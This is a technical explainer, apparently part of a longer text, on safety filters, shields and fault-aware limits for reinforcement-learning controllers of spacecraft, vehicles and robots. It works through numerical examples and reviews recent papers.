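The continuous formula can be dangerous on a slow computer. With α = 2, it would accept the request for +1 m/s² at 60 m. That would be safe if the filter recalculated the bound continuously, but holding the command for one second would make a collision inevitable, as in the Simplex example.

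### Two tests on spacecraft tasks

Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, measured how much a barrier filter degrades performance. They trained a policy to turn a simulated satellite without pointing its telescope into a forbidden cone, such as one around the Sun. Training penalised the policy for approaching the cone. They then ran 10,000 manoeuvres without a filter and repeated the experiment with the filter at two different settings.

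| | No filter | μ = 0.0025 | μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that entered the cone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that did not settle on the target | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Mean settling time | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |
| Mean reward | 7,282 | 7,233 | 6,373 |

The barrier is another form of the stopping margin that replaces distance with a measure of closeness to the cone, and the braking rate with μ. Setting μ to 0.0001 amounts to assuming that the satellite brakes 25 times more weakly, so the filter intervenes much too early. With the better setting, the filter prevented every violation and added less than a second to the settling time.

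The filter allowed for the torque limits and the time between control steps, but the simulation contained no disturbances, so the zero in the table mainly confirms that the filter works when its model is right.

An earlier experiment exposed a filter to real measurement noise. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used drones in a caged laboratory to imitate a small spacecraft flying around another to inspect it. In most runs, 1 m in the laboratory represented 65 m in space. The filter enforced six barrier conditions at once. One kept the spacecraft at least 10 m apart, allowing for the distance needed to slow down, and another kept them within 1,000 m of each other. A third lowered the speed limit as they got closer, from 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.22 m/s at 10 m. The last three limited the speed along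 each axis to 1 m/s.

The team ran six experiments in which the policy and filter used simulated positions and the drone followed the resulting path. They repeated three of them with the drone's measured position fed back to the software. In one of these three, a conventional controller was set to steer toward a collision. With simulated positions, the filter stopped the simulated spacecraft at 10 m, but the drone strayed from the path and crossed the boundary. With measured positions, both the simulated spacecraft and the drone crossed it.

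They then hovered around the 10 m boundary instead of continuing to the centre. This is because the barrier condition requires h to rise when h is negative, since −αh is then positive. The filter kept them from completing the deliberate collision course, but it didn't enforce the 10 m limit. To fix this, Dunlap and colleagues suggest *robust* barrier functions, which allow for disturbances.

Another run applied the filter to a network trained without any of the six limits. The filter often slowed the spacecraft, which then left some points uninspected but used less fuel, equivalent to a speed change of 10 m/s.

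### A fault rule as a game

Barrier functions need quantities that change smoothly, and much of FDIR consists of discrete rules. Take the rule "after a pump fault, valve B stays closed until reset". In *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, it becomes

G( fault → (closed_B W reset) )

G means "at every step". W means that the condition on its left holds until the one on its right becomes true, or forever if that never happens. The more common operator U would also require the reset to happen eventually, which a valve controller can't guarantee.

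To build a shield, software combines the rule with a model of the machine and treats the result as a *safety game*. The controller chooses its actions, the environment chooses when faults occur, and the controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. The *winning region*, which is the recoverable set for a discrete system, contains every state from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the environment does.

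Suppose a tank holds three units of liquid and one unit flows in at every step. If valve B is open, the pump removes up to three units, so the level falls by two or to zero. If B is closed, the level rises by one. The pump may fail at the end of any step in which it runs. A reset takes two steps, during which B must stay closed, and the pump then runs for at least one step. A second rule forbids the tank from overflowing:

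G( level ≤ 3 )

The level can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the pump can be working, two steps from a reset or one step from it. That makes 12 states. The software finds the winning region by repeatedly removing states from which the controller can't avoid losing:

1. If the pump has failed and the level is 3, the valve must stay closed and the tank overflows at the next step. Remove both of these states.
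2. If the level is 2 with two steps to go, the next state is level 3 with one step to go, which the software has just removed. Remove this state too.
3. Every remaining state has an action that leads only to remaining states, so the process stops.

The nine states left form the winning region, and the shield permits only the actions that stay inside it.

| Pump | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
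|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | open or close | open | open | open |
| Failed, two steps to reset | keep closed | keep closed | lost | lost |
| Failed, one step to reset | keep closed | keep closed | keep closed | lost |

The shield forbids closing the valve at level 1 even while the pump still works. Closing it would raise the level to 2, which breaks no rule, but if the pump then failed, the tank would overflow two steps later and the controller could not prevent it.

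Könighofer and colleagues explain that this kind of shield is *maximally permissive* because it allows every action that can't lead to a violation. They also describe probabilistic shields, which enforce a chance constraint rather than a hard one by blocking an action when the probability of staying safe is too low.

### Masking and replacing actions

A *pre-shield* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, which is the action masking described earlier. A *post-shield* lets the policy choose, then replaces the action if it is forbidden.

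Masking and post-shielding can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a policy chooses action A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and the shield forbids A. If the mask removes A and rescales the rest, the policy chooses B with probability 0.75 and C with 0.25, so B is still three times as likely as C. If a post-shield always substitutes C for a forbidden action, C's probability rises to 0.7 and B's stays at 0.3.

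Masking usually makes better use of what the policy has learned, but it requires access to the policy's list of options. A post-shield needs only the final command, so it works with any policy. It also catches a forbidden command caused by a memory error that occurs after masking. A cautious design would use both and run the final check outside the policy's software.

Papers differ in what they mean by "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding". *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active during training and "post-shielding" for one added at deployment. The paper's own shield is post-shielding by this definition, although it changes the policy's probabilities before an action is chosen.

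### Tests of recent shields

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applied the pruning method to a simulated aircraft cruising at an altitude of 35 km and a speed of 2,500 m/s, about eight times the speed of sound. The software divided the aircraft's altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass into roughly 10,000 discrete states. The policy could choose from 20 actions, each combining one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings.

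The hard limits covered air pressure on the vehicle, structural load, heating and Mach number. A softer "safety box" allowed deviations of up to 8,000 m in altitude, 800 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in flight-path angle. The policy could leave the box, but the reward encouraged it to return. The mask applied during training and use, in episodes of up to 400 steps.

In the published example, the aircraft started with its flight-path angle outside the box, returned, and stayed inside without breaking a hard limit. This one simulated flight shows that the method can work but provides little evidence of how reliable it is. Rastgoftar gives no violation rate over many flights and leaves model uncertainty to future work.

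A more basic weakness is that the software checked each discrete state at only one representative point. Suppose each of the four quantities were split into ten bands, giving 10,000 states. If the altitude bands covered only the 16 km of the safety box, each would be 1.6 km deep, and the air at the bottom of a band near 35 km would be over a quarter denser than at the top. An action that meets the pressure limit at the representative point might exceed it lower in the same band. The training procedure also includes a reset for violations of hard limits, though such violations should never happen if the mask is exact. A stronger method would check the worst point in each band, but it would forbid more actions.

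Most shields enforce only *safety* rules, which require that something bad never happens. STARs, a shield by Anand and colleagues, also enforces *liveness* rules, which require that something good eventually happens, for instance that a robot keeps returning to its charger.

For safety, STARs sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. For liveness, it counts how often the robot has passed up a chance to make progress and raises the probability of the useful action accordingly:

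new weight = policy's probability + γ × count

Suppose the policy turns towards the charger with probability 0.1 and γ is also 0.1. After five missed chances, that action's weight is 0.6. The other actions still have a combined weight of 0.9, so its probability after rescaling is 0.4. After 20 missed chances it is 0.7. Operators can raise γ while the robot runs, for example when its battery is low. The software also drops actions whose probability falls below a threshold, so the robot must eventually take the useful action.

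The main test used 383 randomly generated grids, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells, with 100,000 steps in each. The policy maximised its average reward, and the shield had to bring the robot back to certain cells repeatedly. At a similar reward, STARs produced far more visits to these cells than adding randomness to the policy did. Raising γ increased the visits and lowered the reward, especially where the rewarding cells were far from the required ones. In a second test, the shield steered a simulated lunar lander that could already touch down safely to the landing pad, without further training. Anand and colleagues present recordings of this test but report no success rate.

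These results are good evidence that operators can adjust how strongly the shield enforces a liveness rule, but weaker evidence about hard limits, because the grid experiments measured visits and reward rather than prevented violations. Requiring that something happen "eventually" is also too weak for many FDIR rules, which need a deadline like those in bounded-liveness Simplex.

### When no good correction exists

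A filter may find no permitted command because the machine has already left the recoverable set. If a gust pushes the vehicle to h = −2 m at 10 m/s, the formula with α = 0.5 requires braking at 1.1 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 1 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution. Designers have to decide in advance what the software does in this case. Passing on the policy's command is the worst option. The software can instead call the backup controller or relax the condition by the smallest possible amount. In this example both apply full braking, but neither guarantees that the vehicle will stop in time.

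With a shield, engineers can discover this problem before they build anything. If the pump's reset took three steps instead of two, the pruning would remove every state, so no controller could satisfy both rules. A larger tank wouldn't help, because each fault would add three units and the single step between faults might remove only two. The engineers would need a stronger pump, a faster reset or evidence that faults can't follow each other so closely.

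Actuator saturation causes problems when designers choose h without considering the machine's limits. Ames and colleagues first required a car to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. In simulation it did, but its acceleration and braking exceeded the limits for passenger comfort. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 54 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s, would have to brake at 11.1 m/s² to follow this rule, which is more than the acceleration of gravity. They then derived a barrier that includes the available braking force, so that a permitted command exists everywhere in the safe set. If the available force changes over time, a fixed barrier is not enough. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) develops barriers for changing control limits and tests them on the same type of problem.

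Two limits can also conflict even when each can be met alone. If an obstacle ahead requires braking at 0.5 m/s² or more, while a truck close behind allows at most 0.2 m/s², no command satisfies both. Engineers can avoid some of these conflicts by making only the real safety limits hard. Ames and colleagues let the optimisation depart from the driver's desired speed whenever it conflicts with the safe distance. When several limits must all hold, engineers need a recoverable set for the combination. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, constructed one for a car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance at the same time. Their filter also works with an existing controller whose internals are unknown, though they tested it only in simulation.

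A wrong model is harder to handle because the filter still returns a command and everything looks normal. The drone experiment is a mild example. The direct remedy is to add margins for the expected errors, as with the braking vehicle's stopping distance. Könighofer and colleagues describe methods that estimate disturbances during operation to avoid unnecessarily large margins, but a sudden increase in the disturbance can then make the system temporarily unsafe. FDIR can help because a residual larger than the error the filter allows for shows that the filter's guarantee no longer applies and the backup should take over. Changing the filter or shield to match the damaged machine is a separate task.

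The last problem is the model's size, which is also a problem for tables of fixed limits. Adding a fifth quantity with ten bands would increase Rastgoftar's 10,000 states to 100,000. For STARs, the worst-case computing time grows as a power of the number of states, and the exponent increases with the complexity of the rule. Engineers can keep the model small by including only what matters for safety, or use a barrier function, which needs no table. For groups of robots, Könighofer and colleagues describe splitting one large shield into several that each supervise a few robots.

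Looking only a limited number of steps ahead also saves computation. Könighofer and colleagues report that researchers used this method to enforce 43 safety rules in 31 Atari video games, and that it produced the safest learned players at the time. But the shield can miss a violation that occurs just after the last step it checks. In the tank example, a shield that looked two steps ahead would let the policy close the valve at level 1, and the tank could overflow on the third step.

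## Safe limits after a component fails

A recoverable set computed for healthy hardware is no longer valid when the hardware changes. At 10 m/s, the braking vehicle needs 50 m to stop with healthy brakes, but 100 m if a fault halves its deceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s². A monitor that still uses the healthy limit starts braking 50 m from the obstacle, and the vehicle hits it at 7.1 m/s.

The time it takes to detect and isolate a fault adds to the stopping distance. Suppose two hydraulic circuits each supply half the braking, and a leak in one drains the pressure from both until the software detects it and closes a valve between them. If that takes 2 s, the vehicle covers 20 m at constant speed and then needs 100 m to stop on the remaining circuit. It must therefore have a margin of 120 m when the leak begins, before the software has detected it.

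### Limits for undetected faults

Until the software has excluded a fault, the limits must hold for every fault mode on the design list that could be present undetected. Let M be the set of these modes, including the healthy one, and let f_m(x, u) be the state that follows command u in mode m. If the faults in M can stay undetected indefinitely, the recoverable set R_M has this property:

for every x in R_M, some u in U gives f_m(x, u) in R_M for every m in M

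A single command has to work in every possible mode, because the software hasn't identified which mode the machine is in. Suppose the vehicle can't brake and is heading for a pillar that it could pass on either side. One possible fault disables left steering, and another disables right steering. If the software had identified the fault, it could steer in the direction that still works. If it has to try left, wait 2 s to check whether the vehicle responds, and then try right, it needs an extra 20 m.

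Covering every undetected fault is burdensome, so designers look for faults they can exclude. A test can exclude a fault that develops slowly. If brake pads lose at most 1% of their braking force in an hour, passing a brake test in the morning rules out losing half that force by the afternoon. But no test can rule out a leak that could start a second later.

Designers may decide to accept the risk of a sudden fault. Suppose a leak occurs once in 10,000 hours, and the vehicle spends 1% of its time in states where it could stop with healthy brakes but not after a leak. A leak will then occur in one of those states about once in a million hours, and the safety case has to include that rate.

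Diagnosis can also relax a limit. Once the software has closed the valve, the 2 s delay is over, and the distance needed at 10 m/s falls from 120 m to 100 m. This leaves no margin for a second leak, which is a good reason to stop or enter safe mode soon after the first.

### Detection delay and false alarms

Detection time depends partly on how many false alarms the operators will tolerate. Suppose the software computes a residual once a second, and on a healthy machine the residuals are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each residual has a probability of 0.0027 of falling more than 3σ from zero, so with 86,400 readings a day, a 3σ threshold gives about 233 false alarms daily.

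If the software waits for three consecutive readings beyond the threshold, the probability falls to 0.0027³, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so a false alarm occurs about once in 590 days. The third reading comes 2 s after the first, which accounts for the 20 m in the leak example. A leak that starts just after a reading can go unnoticed for up to another second, so a careful designer would allow 130 m.

Raising the threshold is another way to reduce false alarms. The better choice depends on how far the fault shifts the residual.

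| Alarm rule | False alarms | Average readings to detect a 4σ shift | Average readings to detect an 8σ shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3σ | 233 a day | 1.2 | 1 |
| Three in a row beyond 3σ | one in 590 days | 4.3 | 3 |
| One reading beyond 5.6σ | one in 540 days | 18 | 1 |

The high threshold is faster for a large, sudden fault and much slower for a moderate one. Many systems could reasonably run both rules at once.

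A hard constraint needs a maximum detection time, not just an average. Under the three-in-a-row rule, an 8σ shift remains undetected after three readings about one time in a million, so designers can treat three readings as the maximum if that risk is acceptable. Smaller shifts have no such maximum, so the limits must always allow for them. If σ is 0.02 m/s² in a braking test, the software may be slow to detect any loss of less than 0.16 m/s². The monitor's limits must then be based on brakes that provide only 0.84 m/s², even when no fault has been detected, which raises the stopping distance from 50 m to 59.5 m.

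These numbers are also correct only if the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the one before. If an electrical disturbance typically lasts five seconds, three consecutive readings give little more protection than one. The jumps in InnoCube's wheel-speed readings show why engineers should measure the noise on the real sensor.

If a response is reversible and does little harm, the vehicle's software can use it before a fault is confirmed. The software could close the valve between the brake circuits at the first reading beyond 3σ and reopen it if the next two look normal. False alarms would keep the valve closed for less than eight minutes a day. If the leak were real, only one circuit would drain after that first reading, so the vehicle would keep some braking during the following 2 s instead of losing it all.

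### Wrong diagnoses

Detecting a fault is easier than identifying it. Suppose the software commands braking at 1 m/s² but measures only 0.5. Either the brakes are weak or the sensor reads too low. If the software wrongly attributes the fault to the sensor, it keeps the 50 m limit and the vehicle can hit the obstacle. If it wrongly attributes the fault to the brakes, it switches to 100 m and the vehicle just leaves more room than it needs. The software should therefore keep both faults in M and apply the stricter limit until another measurement shows which one occurred.

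Sometimes neither choice is clearly safer. A satellite with four reaction wheels may need three of them. If wheel 2 loses power and the software switches off wheel 3 by mistake, only two working wheels remain. The software would do better to send each suspect wheel a short torque pulse first and check which one fails to respond.

A faulty sensor can also cause both the policy and the monitor to act wrongly. Suppose the speed sensor reads half the true speed and the policy is set to hold 10 m/s. The vehicle accelerates until the sensor reads 10 m/s, when its true speed is 20 m/s. The monitor uses the same reading, so it starts to brake 50 m from an obstacle, but the vehicle needs 200 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

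The distance sensor could reveal this fault, because the distance to a stationary obstacle shrinks by 20 m each second while the speed sensor reads 10 m/s. The monitor needs at least one measurement that doesn't share the policy's source of error.

### Faults that the policy hides

A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a vehicle normally slows down at 0.4 m/s² and a fault halves its braking. The controller compensates by commanding 0.8 m/s², which produces the desired 0.4 m/s². The speed stays on target, so a check on speed error doesn't detect the fault. But in an emergency that requires 1 m/s², the vehicle gets only 0.5 m/s².

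Conventional feedback controllers hide faults in the same way, which engineers call *fault masking*. Software can detect a masked fault by comparing each command with the actuator's response. In this example, the software sends 0.8 and measures 0.4, so the residual is −0.4 even though the speed is right. The software has to use the command that reaches the actuator, since a filter may have changed the policy's output.

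Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues (2026), in *Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery*, derive a bound that helps to explain masking. They consider a cloud of possible states rather than a single trajectory, and ask how far apart two faults can drive the clouds. In a system whose controller pulls neighbouring trajectories together at a rate |α|, the long-run distance between the clouds is at most

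κd / |α|

where d measures how differently the two faults and the associated noise act on the machine, and κ is a constant that depends on how the stability proof measures distance. If the other quantities stay the same, a controller that pulls trajectories together twice as strongly halves this maximum. The result is only an upper bound, so it can't show that two faults will be easy to tell apart. It does suggest that a controller that suppresses disturbances well may leave less evidence of what caused them.

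Some faults can't be detected until the machine uses the faulty part. Weak brakes, for example, produce no residual while the vehicle cruises. The software can brake briefly before the vehicle approaches anything, and let it come closer only if the response is normal. This test takes a little time and adds some wear, but it rules out these slow-to-detect faults before the vehicle needs its brakes.

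### One strict limit or several

The simplest remedy is to compute one set of limits for the worst fault on the list and use it all the time. The vehicle then has to satisfy

d ≥ 2v + v²

which allows for 2 s without brakes and then braking at 0.5 m/s². At 50 m from an obstacle it may travel at 6.1 m/s instead of 10. In return, the guarantee covers every fault on the list without depending on the diagnosis, although the software must still close the valve within 2 s.

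This approach fails if one fault is so severe that no useful recoverable set remains. If the vehicle could permanently lose both brake circuits, it could never safely move towards anything. Engineers would have to add an independent brake or show that the fault is rare enough to leave off the list.

The other conventional remedy is a separate set of limits for each diagnosed mode. Engineers compute the sets in advance, and FDIR selects one. If each of four wheels can be healthy, at half strength or dead, there are 81 combinations, but only 9 if at most one wheel has a fault. Each set took about 20 minutes to compute for a simulated racing car that used a Simplex monitor. At that rate, 81 sets would take 27 hours and 9 sets would take 3 hours.

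Switching to a new set after a fault doesn't keep the machine safe if it is already outside that set. Suppose the vehicle is 60 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, which the healthy limit allows, and FDIR correctly reports that the brakes are at half strength. The new limit is 100 m, so even if the vehicle brakes immediately, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The limits for the healthy mode must therefore keep the machine inside the set for every fault that may come next, with an allowance for the detection delay.

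Each mode also needs its own backup controller, as the failure of Integral's thruster-based safe mode showed.

### Limits that adapt while the machine runs

A list of modes can't contain every degree of wear. Instead of choosing from a list, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove a shield safe for a whole range of values and narrow the range with measurements. In their introductory example, a train's actual acceleration depends on the commanded value u:

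acceleration = θu + φ

Neither θ nor φ is known in advance. If the strongest brake command is B, the shield can rely on a braking rate of

b = θ_low·B − φ_high

where θ_low is a proved lower bound on θ and φ_high is an upper bound on φ. The shield permits a command only if the train could carry it out for one control cycle and still stop in time at rate b.

Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the initial bounds are 0.5 for θ and 0.1 for φ. The guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 m/s², so the train needs 125 m to stop from 10 m/s. If measurements later tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.02, the rate rises to 0.88 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 57 m. The engineers don't have to redo the safety proof after this change, because it covers all bounds that satisfy its conditions.

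Measurement noise can make a bound wrong, so each statistical update uses up part of a fixed safety budget ε. A second learned policy may decide which measurements to combine and when to use the budget, but it must not see the measured values, because it could then take ten measurements and keep only the most favourable one. If the initial bounds and the model are correct, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

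Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated trains on unknown slopes, a robot looking for a bridge in the dark, and an aircraft avoiding another. They compared three versions of each controller. The crash figures are averages over several training runs.

| Task | Measure | No shield | Fixed cautious shield | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | crashes in training | 110.7 | 0 | 0 |
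| Train on a hill | reward after training | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Aircraft avoidance | crashes in training | 987 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft avoidance | reward after training | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The safety budget was 0.001 for the whole hill experiment and 10⁻⁷ per episode in the other experiments. These chance constraints are strict but not quite hard. The software required 32 proofs for all the tasks. Of these, 27 were automatic or needed trivial guidance, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

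The experiments did not include brakes that weakened during a run, and the method doesn't seem suited to that without changes. The software replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one. If it has set a lower bound of 0.88 m/s² on braking and the braking then drops to 0.5 m/s², it keeps the old bound and the 57 m limit. FDIR would have to reset the bounds when it detects a fault, and the train would still need enough margin to cover the time before detection.

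Part of the method suggests a better way to handle slow wear. On a track of varying slope, the shield widens the margin on its estimate as the train moves away from where it took the measurement, at the fastest rate the slope could change. Designers could do the same with time. If the brakes can lose at most 0.01 m/s² of deceleration in an hour, then ten hours after the last measurement the shield would assume a deceleration of 0.78 m/s² and require a stopping distance of 64 m.

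### When the rules themselves stop working

A fault can also invalidate a rule's logic. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine where a pump must run after high water and stay off after methane, because methane can explode. A shield can enforce both rules if high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules conflict and the shield has no valid action.

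Their system repairs the specification while it operates:

1. A checker notices that an assumption has failed and pauses the policy.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether any controller can still satisfy all the rules.
4. If none can, the learning program weakens the rules too.
5. The software builds a new shield from the result.

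In the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. Over ten training runs, a fixed shield that enforced both original rules succeeded in every training episode but failed in every episode after the assumption broke. The repaired shield succeeded in every episode after the break and replaced the policy's action in 19% of steps.

Success here means satisfying the repaired rules, which are weaker than the originals. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a controller can always satisfy the repaired specification and continue from the current state. This guarantee holds because the procedure may weaken the rules until a controller can satisfy them. In this case, it weakened the rule that prevents flooding. On a spacecraft, engineers should mark in advance which limits the software may never weaken, and decide which takes priority if two conflict.

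A second test used the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield assumed that oxygen fell by one unit per step, but in the evaluation it fell twice as fast below a certain level, much like a leak. The static shields almost always failed. The repaired shield met the oxygen rule in every episode and dropped only the goals that had become impossible, such as reaching certain divers. It scored 58.8 points on average, against 75.6 for a shield built from the correct rules in advance. With five runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

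The repair starts only after the assumption has failed, when, according to the paper, the guarantees may no longer hold. The machine keeps moving while the policy is paused, so a backup controller has to keep it safe until the repair is finished. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s covers 10 m for every second the repair takes.

### Recalculating recoverability at every step

A monitor that simulates the recovery before each command, as in the implicit form of Simplex, needs neither a repaired rule nor a new bound. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot that navigates with a laser scanner. Its filter predicts how the robot would slow to a stop and checks 120 laser directions at 20 moments along the way. It combines these 2,400 conditions and a few others into one number that is nonnegative only if they all hold. It then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the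 resulting barrier condition. This takes 2.5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 30.5 for solving the full problem directly.

The robot was trained on five maps and tested on others. In simulation, it reached the goal in 98.8% of attempts on the most familiar new map, 88.6% on a harder one and 61.4% on the hardest. A real robot succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts on one course and 23 of 30 on another. Most of these rates are much higher than those of filters that checked only the current state, but every failed attempt in simulation ended in a collision, a fall or contact with a wall.

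That doesn't contradict the proof, which applies to a simplified, continuous-time model of the robot and covers the predicted stop only at the sampled moments. The real filter updates ten times a second, and the robot's legs don't follow commands exactly.

The experiments varied the obstacles but used a healthy robot, so they provide little evidence about faults. The design could still be useful for FDIR because it doesn't require computing a new recoverable set when the machine changes. Suppose that in the model, the robot's speed decays at a rate of 2 per second, so the robot stops within 0.5 m from 1 m/s. If FDIR detects that a weak leg motor has halved the rate, it can update that one number, and the filter will allow 1 m for stopping from the next step onwards. Until FDIR updates it, the filter will overestimate the robot's ability to stop.

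### Learned tolerance and learned diagnosis

Another approach is to train the policy on simulated faults so that it can handle a fault without identifying it. *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues, 2025) does this for a satellite with an unresponsive reaction wheel. The policy also learns from failed manoeuvres, because training treats the orientation the satellite reached as if it had been the goal. Training handles the torque adjustment for each wheel separately, to prevent the policy from over- or undercorrecting when one wheel fails.

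El-Dalahmeh and colleagues report that, in simulation, their learned controller keeps pointing error much smaller and rotation steadier after a fault than a conventional controller or three other learning methods do. For FDIR, a more informative comparison would be with a conventional controller that uses the identity of the failed wheel to redistribute torque among the others.

Fault tolerance is useful because the policy can start to compensate before the diagnosis is complete. But training alone provides no guarantees, and it can't expand the set of states from which recovery is physically possible. If a satellite has only three reaction wheels at right angles and one fails, no policy can use the other two to produce torque about the failed wheel's axis. A policy trained to tolerate faults is also especially likely to mask a fault from a monitor that checks only pointing error.

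Ibrahim and colleagues use learning for the diagnosis as well. They train a model to predict how a satellite's possible states spread out under different faults. During operation, the software searches for the fault values that best explain the measurements. It then adds a correction to the ordinary controller's command to steer the satellite back towards its normal behaviour.

The simulated satellite had four wheels, each with a loss-of-effectiveness coefficient between 0 and 1. The main test used coefficients of 0.15, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.25, a combination absent from the training data. After 10 seconds of measurements, the software estimated all four to within 0.002, although the running error plotted for the same case ends at 0.082. The average error for 25 random combinations was 0.007. The correction reduced the mean tracking error from 7.48 to 0.57.

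These are good results for a difficult case with four damaged wheels, but the conditions were favourable. The faults were constant, and the software received measurements of every state, including all the wheel speeds. A failed wheel-speed sensor would make the problem much harder.

The guarantee also has the wrong form for a hard constraint. It bounds the *2-Wasserstein distance* between the predicted and true clouds of states, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the points of one cloud must move to match the other. A distance of 0.1 could mean that every state is wrong by 0.1, or that 99% are exactly right and 1% are wrong by 1. If an error of 1 would break a limit, a monitor has to prevent the second case. The bound is also loose, since the measured distance in the main test was about 3 and the bound was 226.

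### Which information may change a limit

The remedies differ most in how they handle a fault that starts while the machine is running.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | A fault that starts during operation |
|---|---|---|
| One worst-case limit | no violation for any listed fault | covered from the start |
| Limits for each diagnosed mode | no violation if the diagnosis is right | covered if the earlier limits allow for the detection delay |
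| Feng and colleagues' shield | safe with probability at least 1 − ε | not covered unless FDIR resets the bounds |
| Georgescu and colleagues' repair | the repaired rules can be met | covered only after the repair |
| Cinun and Hu's filter | no violation in the simplified model | covered only after FDIR updates the model |
| Fault-tolerant policy | nothing from training alone | the policy may compensate |
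| Ibrahim and colleagues' diagnosis | a bound on clouds of states | the tests used constant faults |

Several of these can work together if the software lets a learned diagnosis add a fault to M but never remove one. A false report of weak brakes would then slow the vehicle unnecessarily, while a false report of healthy brakes would change nothing, because the limits would still cover the undetected fault. Relaxing a limit would require a conventional test, such as measuring deceleration while briefly applying the brakes fully.

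In the leak example, this test would have to show that the remaining circuit delivers 0.5 m/s² before the monitor relaxed the limit from 120 m to 100 m. The policy would then receive the fault mode as an extra input so it could plan for weaker brakes.

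## What the policy learns under the constraints

Designers can train a policy with the hard limits switched on or off. If they are on, the machine sometimes carries out a different command from the one the policy proposed, and the training program has to learn from the result. The monitor enforces the limits in service either way, but the choice affects how well the policy works within them and what it would do if the monitor failed.

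### One corrected command

Reinforcement learning improves a policy using *transitions*, records that each contain an observation, a command, the reward and the next observation. Suppose the braking vehicle is 60 m from an obstacle, moving at 10 m/s, and the reward is one point per metre travelled. The policy proposes +1 m/s², and the barrier filter changes this to −0.5 m/s². After one second at that command, the vehicle has travelled 9.75 m and is 50.25 m from the obstacle, moving at 9.5 m/s. The designer can record this second of driving as a transition in several ways.

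| What the program records | Command | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | +1 | 9.75 |
| Proposed command with a penalty | +1 | 7.50 |
| Executed command | −0.5 | 9.75 |
| Both commands | −0.5, and +1 | 9.75, and a simulated result |

The penalty in the second row is the square of the 1.5 m/s² correction, or 2.25 points.

Recording the proposed command treats the filter as part of the environment. The record is accurate, because proposing +1 in this state does lead to 50.25 m and 9.5 m/s. The penalty discourages the policy from proposing +1, which the record alone does not do.

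Recording the executed command teaches the policy what braking at 0.5 m/s² achieves but nothing about accelerating. An *off-policy* algorithm such as soft actor-critic (SAC) can learn from this record even though another controller chose the command. An *on-policy* algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) can't use it properly, because it assumes that the policy chose the command itself. Suppose the policy draws its commands from a bell curve centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The executed command is five standard deviations from the centre, so it shifts the centre about five times as far as a typical sample would. The centre moves towards braking if the outcome was better than expected, and towards even stronger acceleration if it was worse.

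The last row is the Neural Simplex method, which adds a simulated outcome for the rejected command. This gives the policy the most information but needs a model that can predict what the dangerous command would have done.

Designers also have to decide whether to give the policy an extra input that indicates interventions. This matters most when the monitor's decisions depend on past events as well as the current state. The rover's backup, for example, took over at one distance from an obstacle and returned control at a greater one. Between those distances, the policy's command had an effect only if the policy was in control. Without an input indicating whether it is, situations that look identical to the policy lead to different results, and it can't learn what causes the difference.

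### Many proposals, one result

At 60 m and 10 m/s, the filter turns every request above −0.5 m/s² into −0.5, so requests for +1, 0 and −0.4 all earn 9.75 points. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and analyse how it weakens learning. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the total reward that will follow a command, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. Beyond the filter's boundary, an accurate critic's estimate is flat in the direction of the correction, so the policy has no slope to follow back to the permitted commands. An inaccurate critic may help, because its errors can leave some slope.

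A squared penalty restores the slope by subtracting 2.25 points for +1, 0.25 for 0 and 0.01 for −0.4. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier work found that penalties proportional to the correction often produced better policies than constant penalties or none, and experiments with real quadrotors confirmed this.

Another option is to build the filter into the policy as its last step, so that the training program can calculate how the executed command changes with the proposed one. But the executed command doesn't change in the direction of the correction, so the slope there is zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is inside or outside the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm with the filter inside, although a suitable penalty could make that design match or beat the other.

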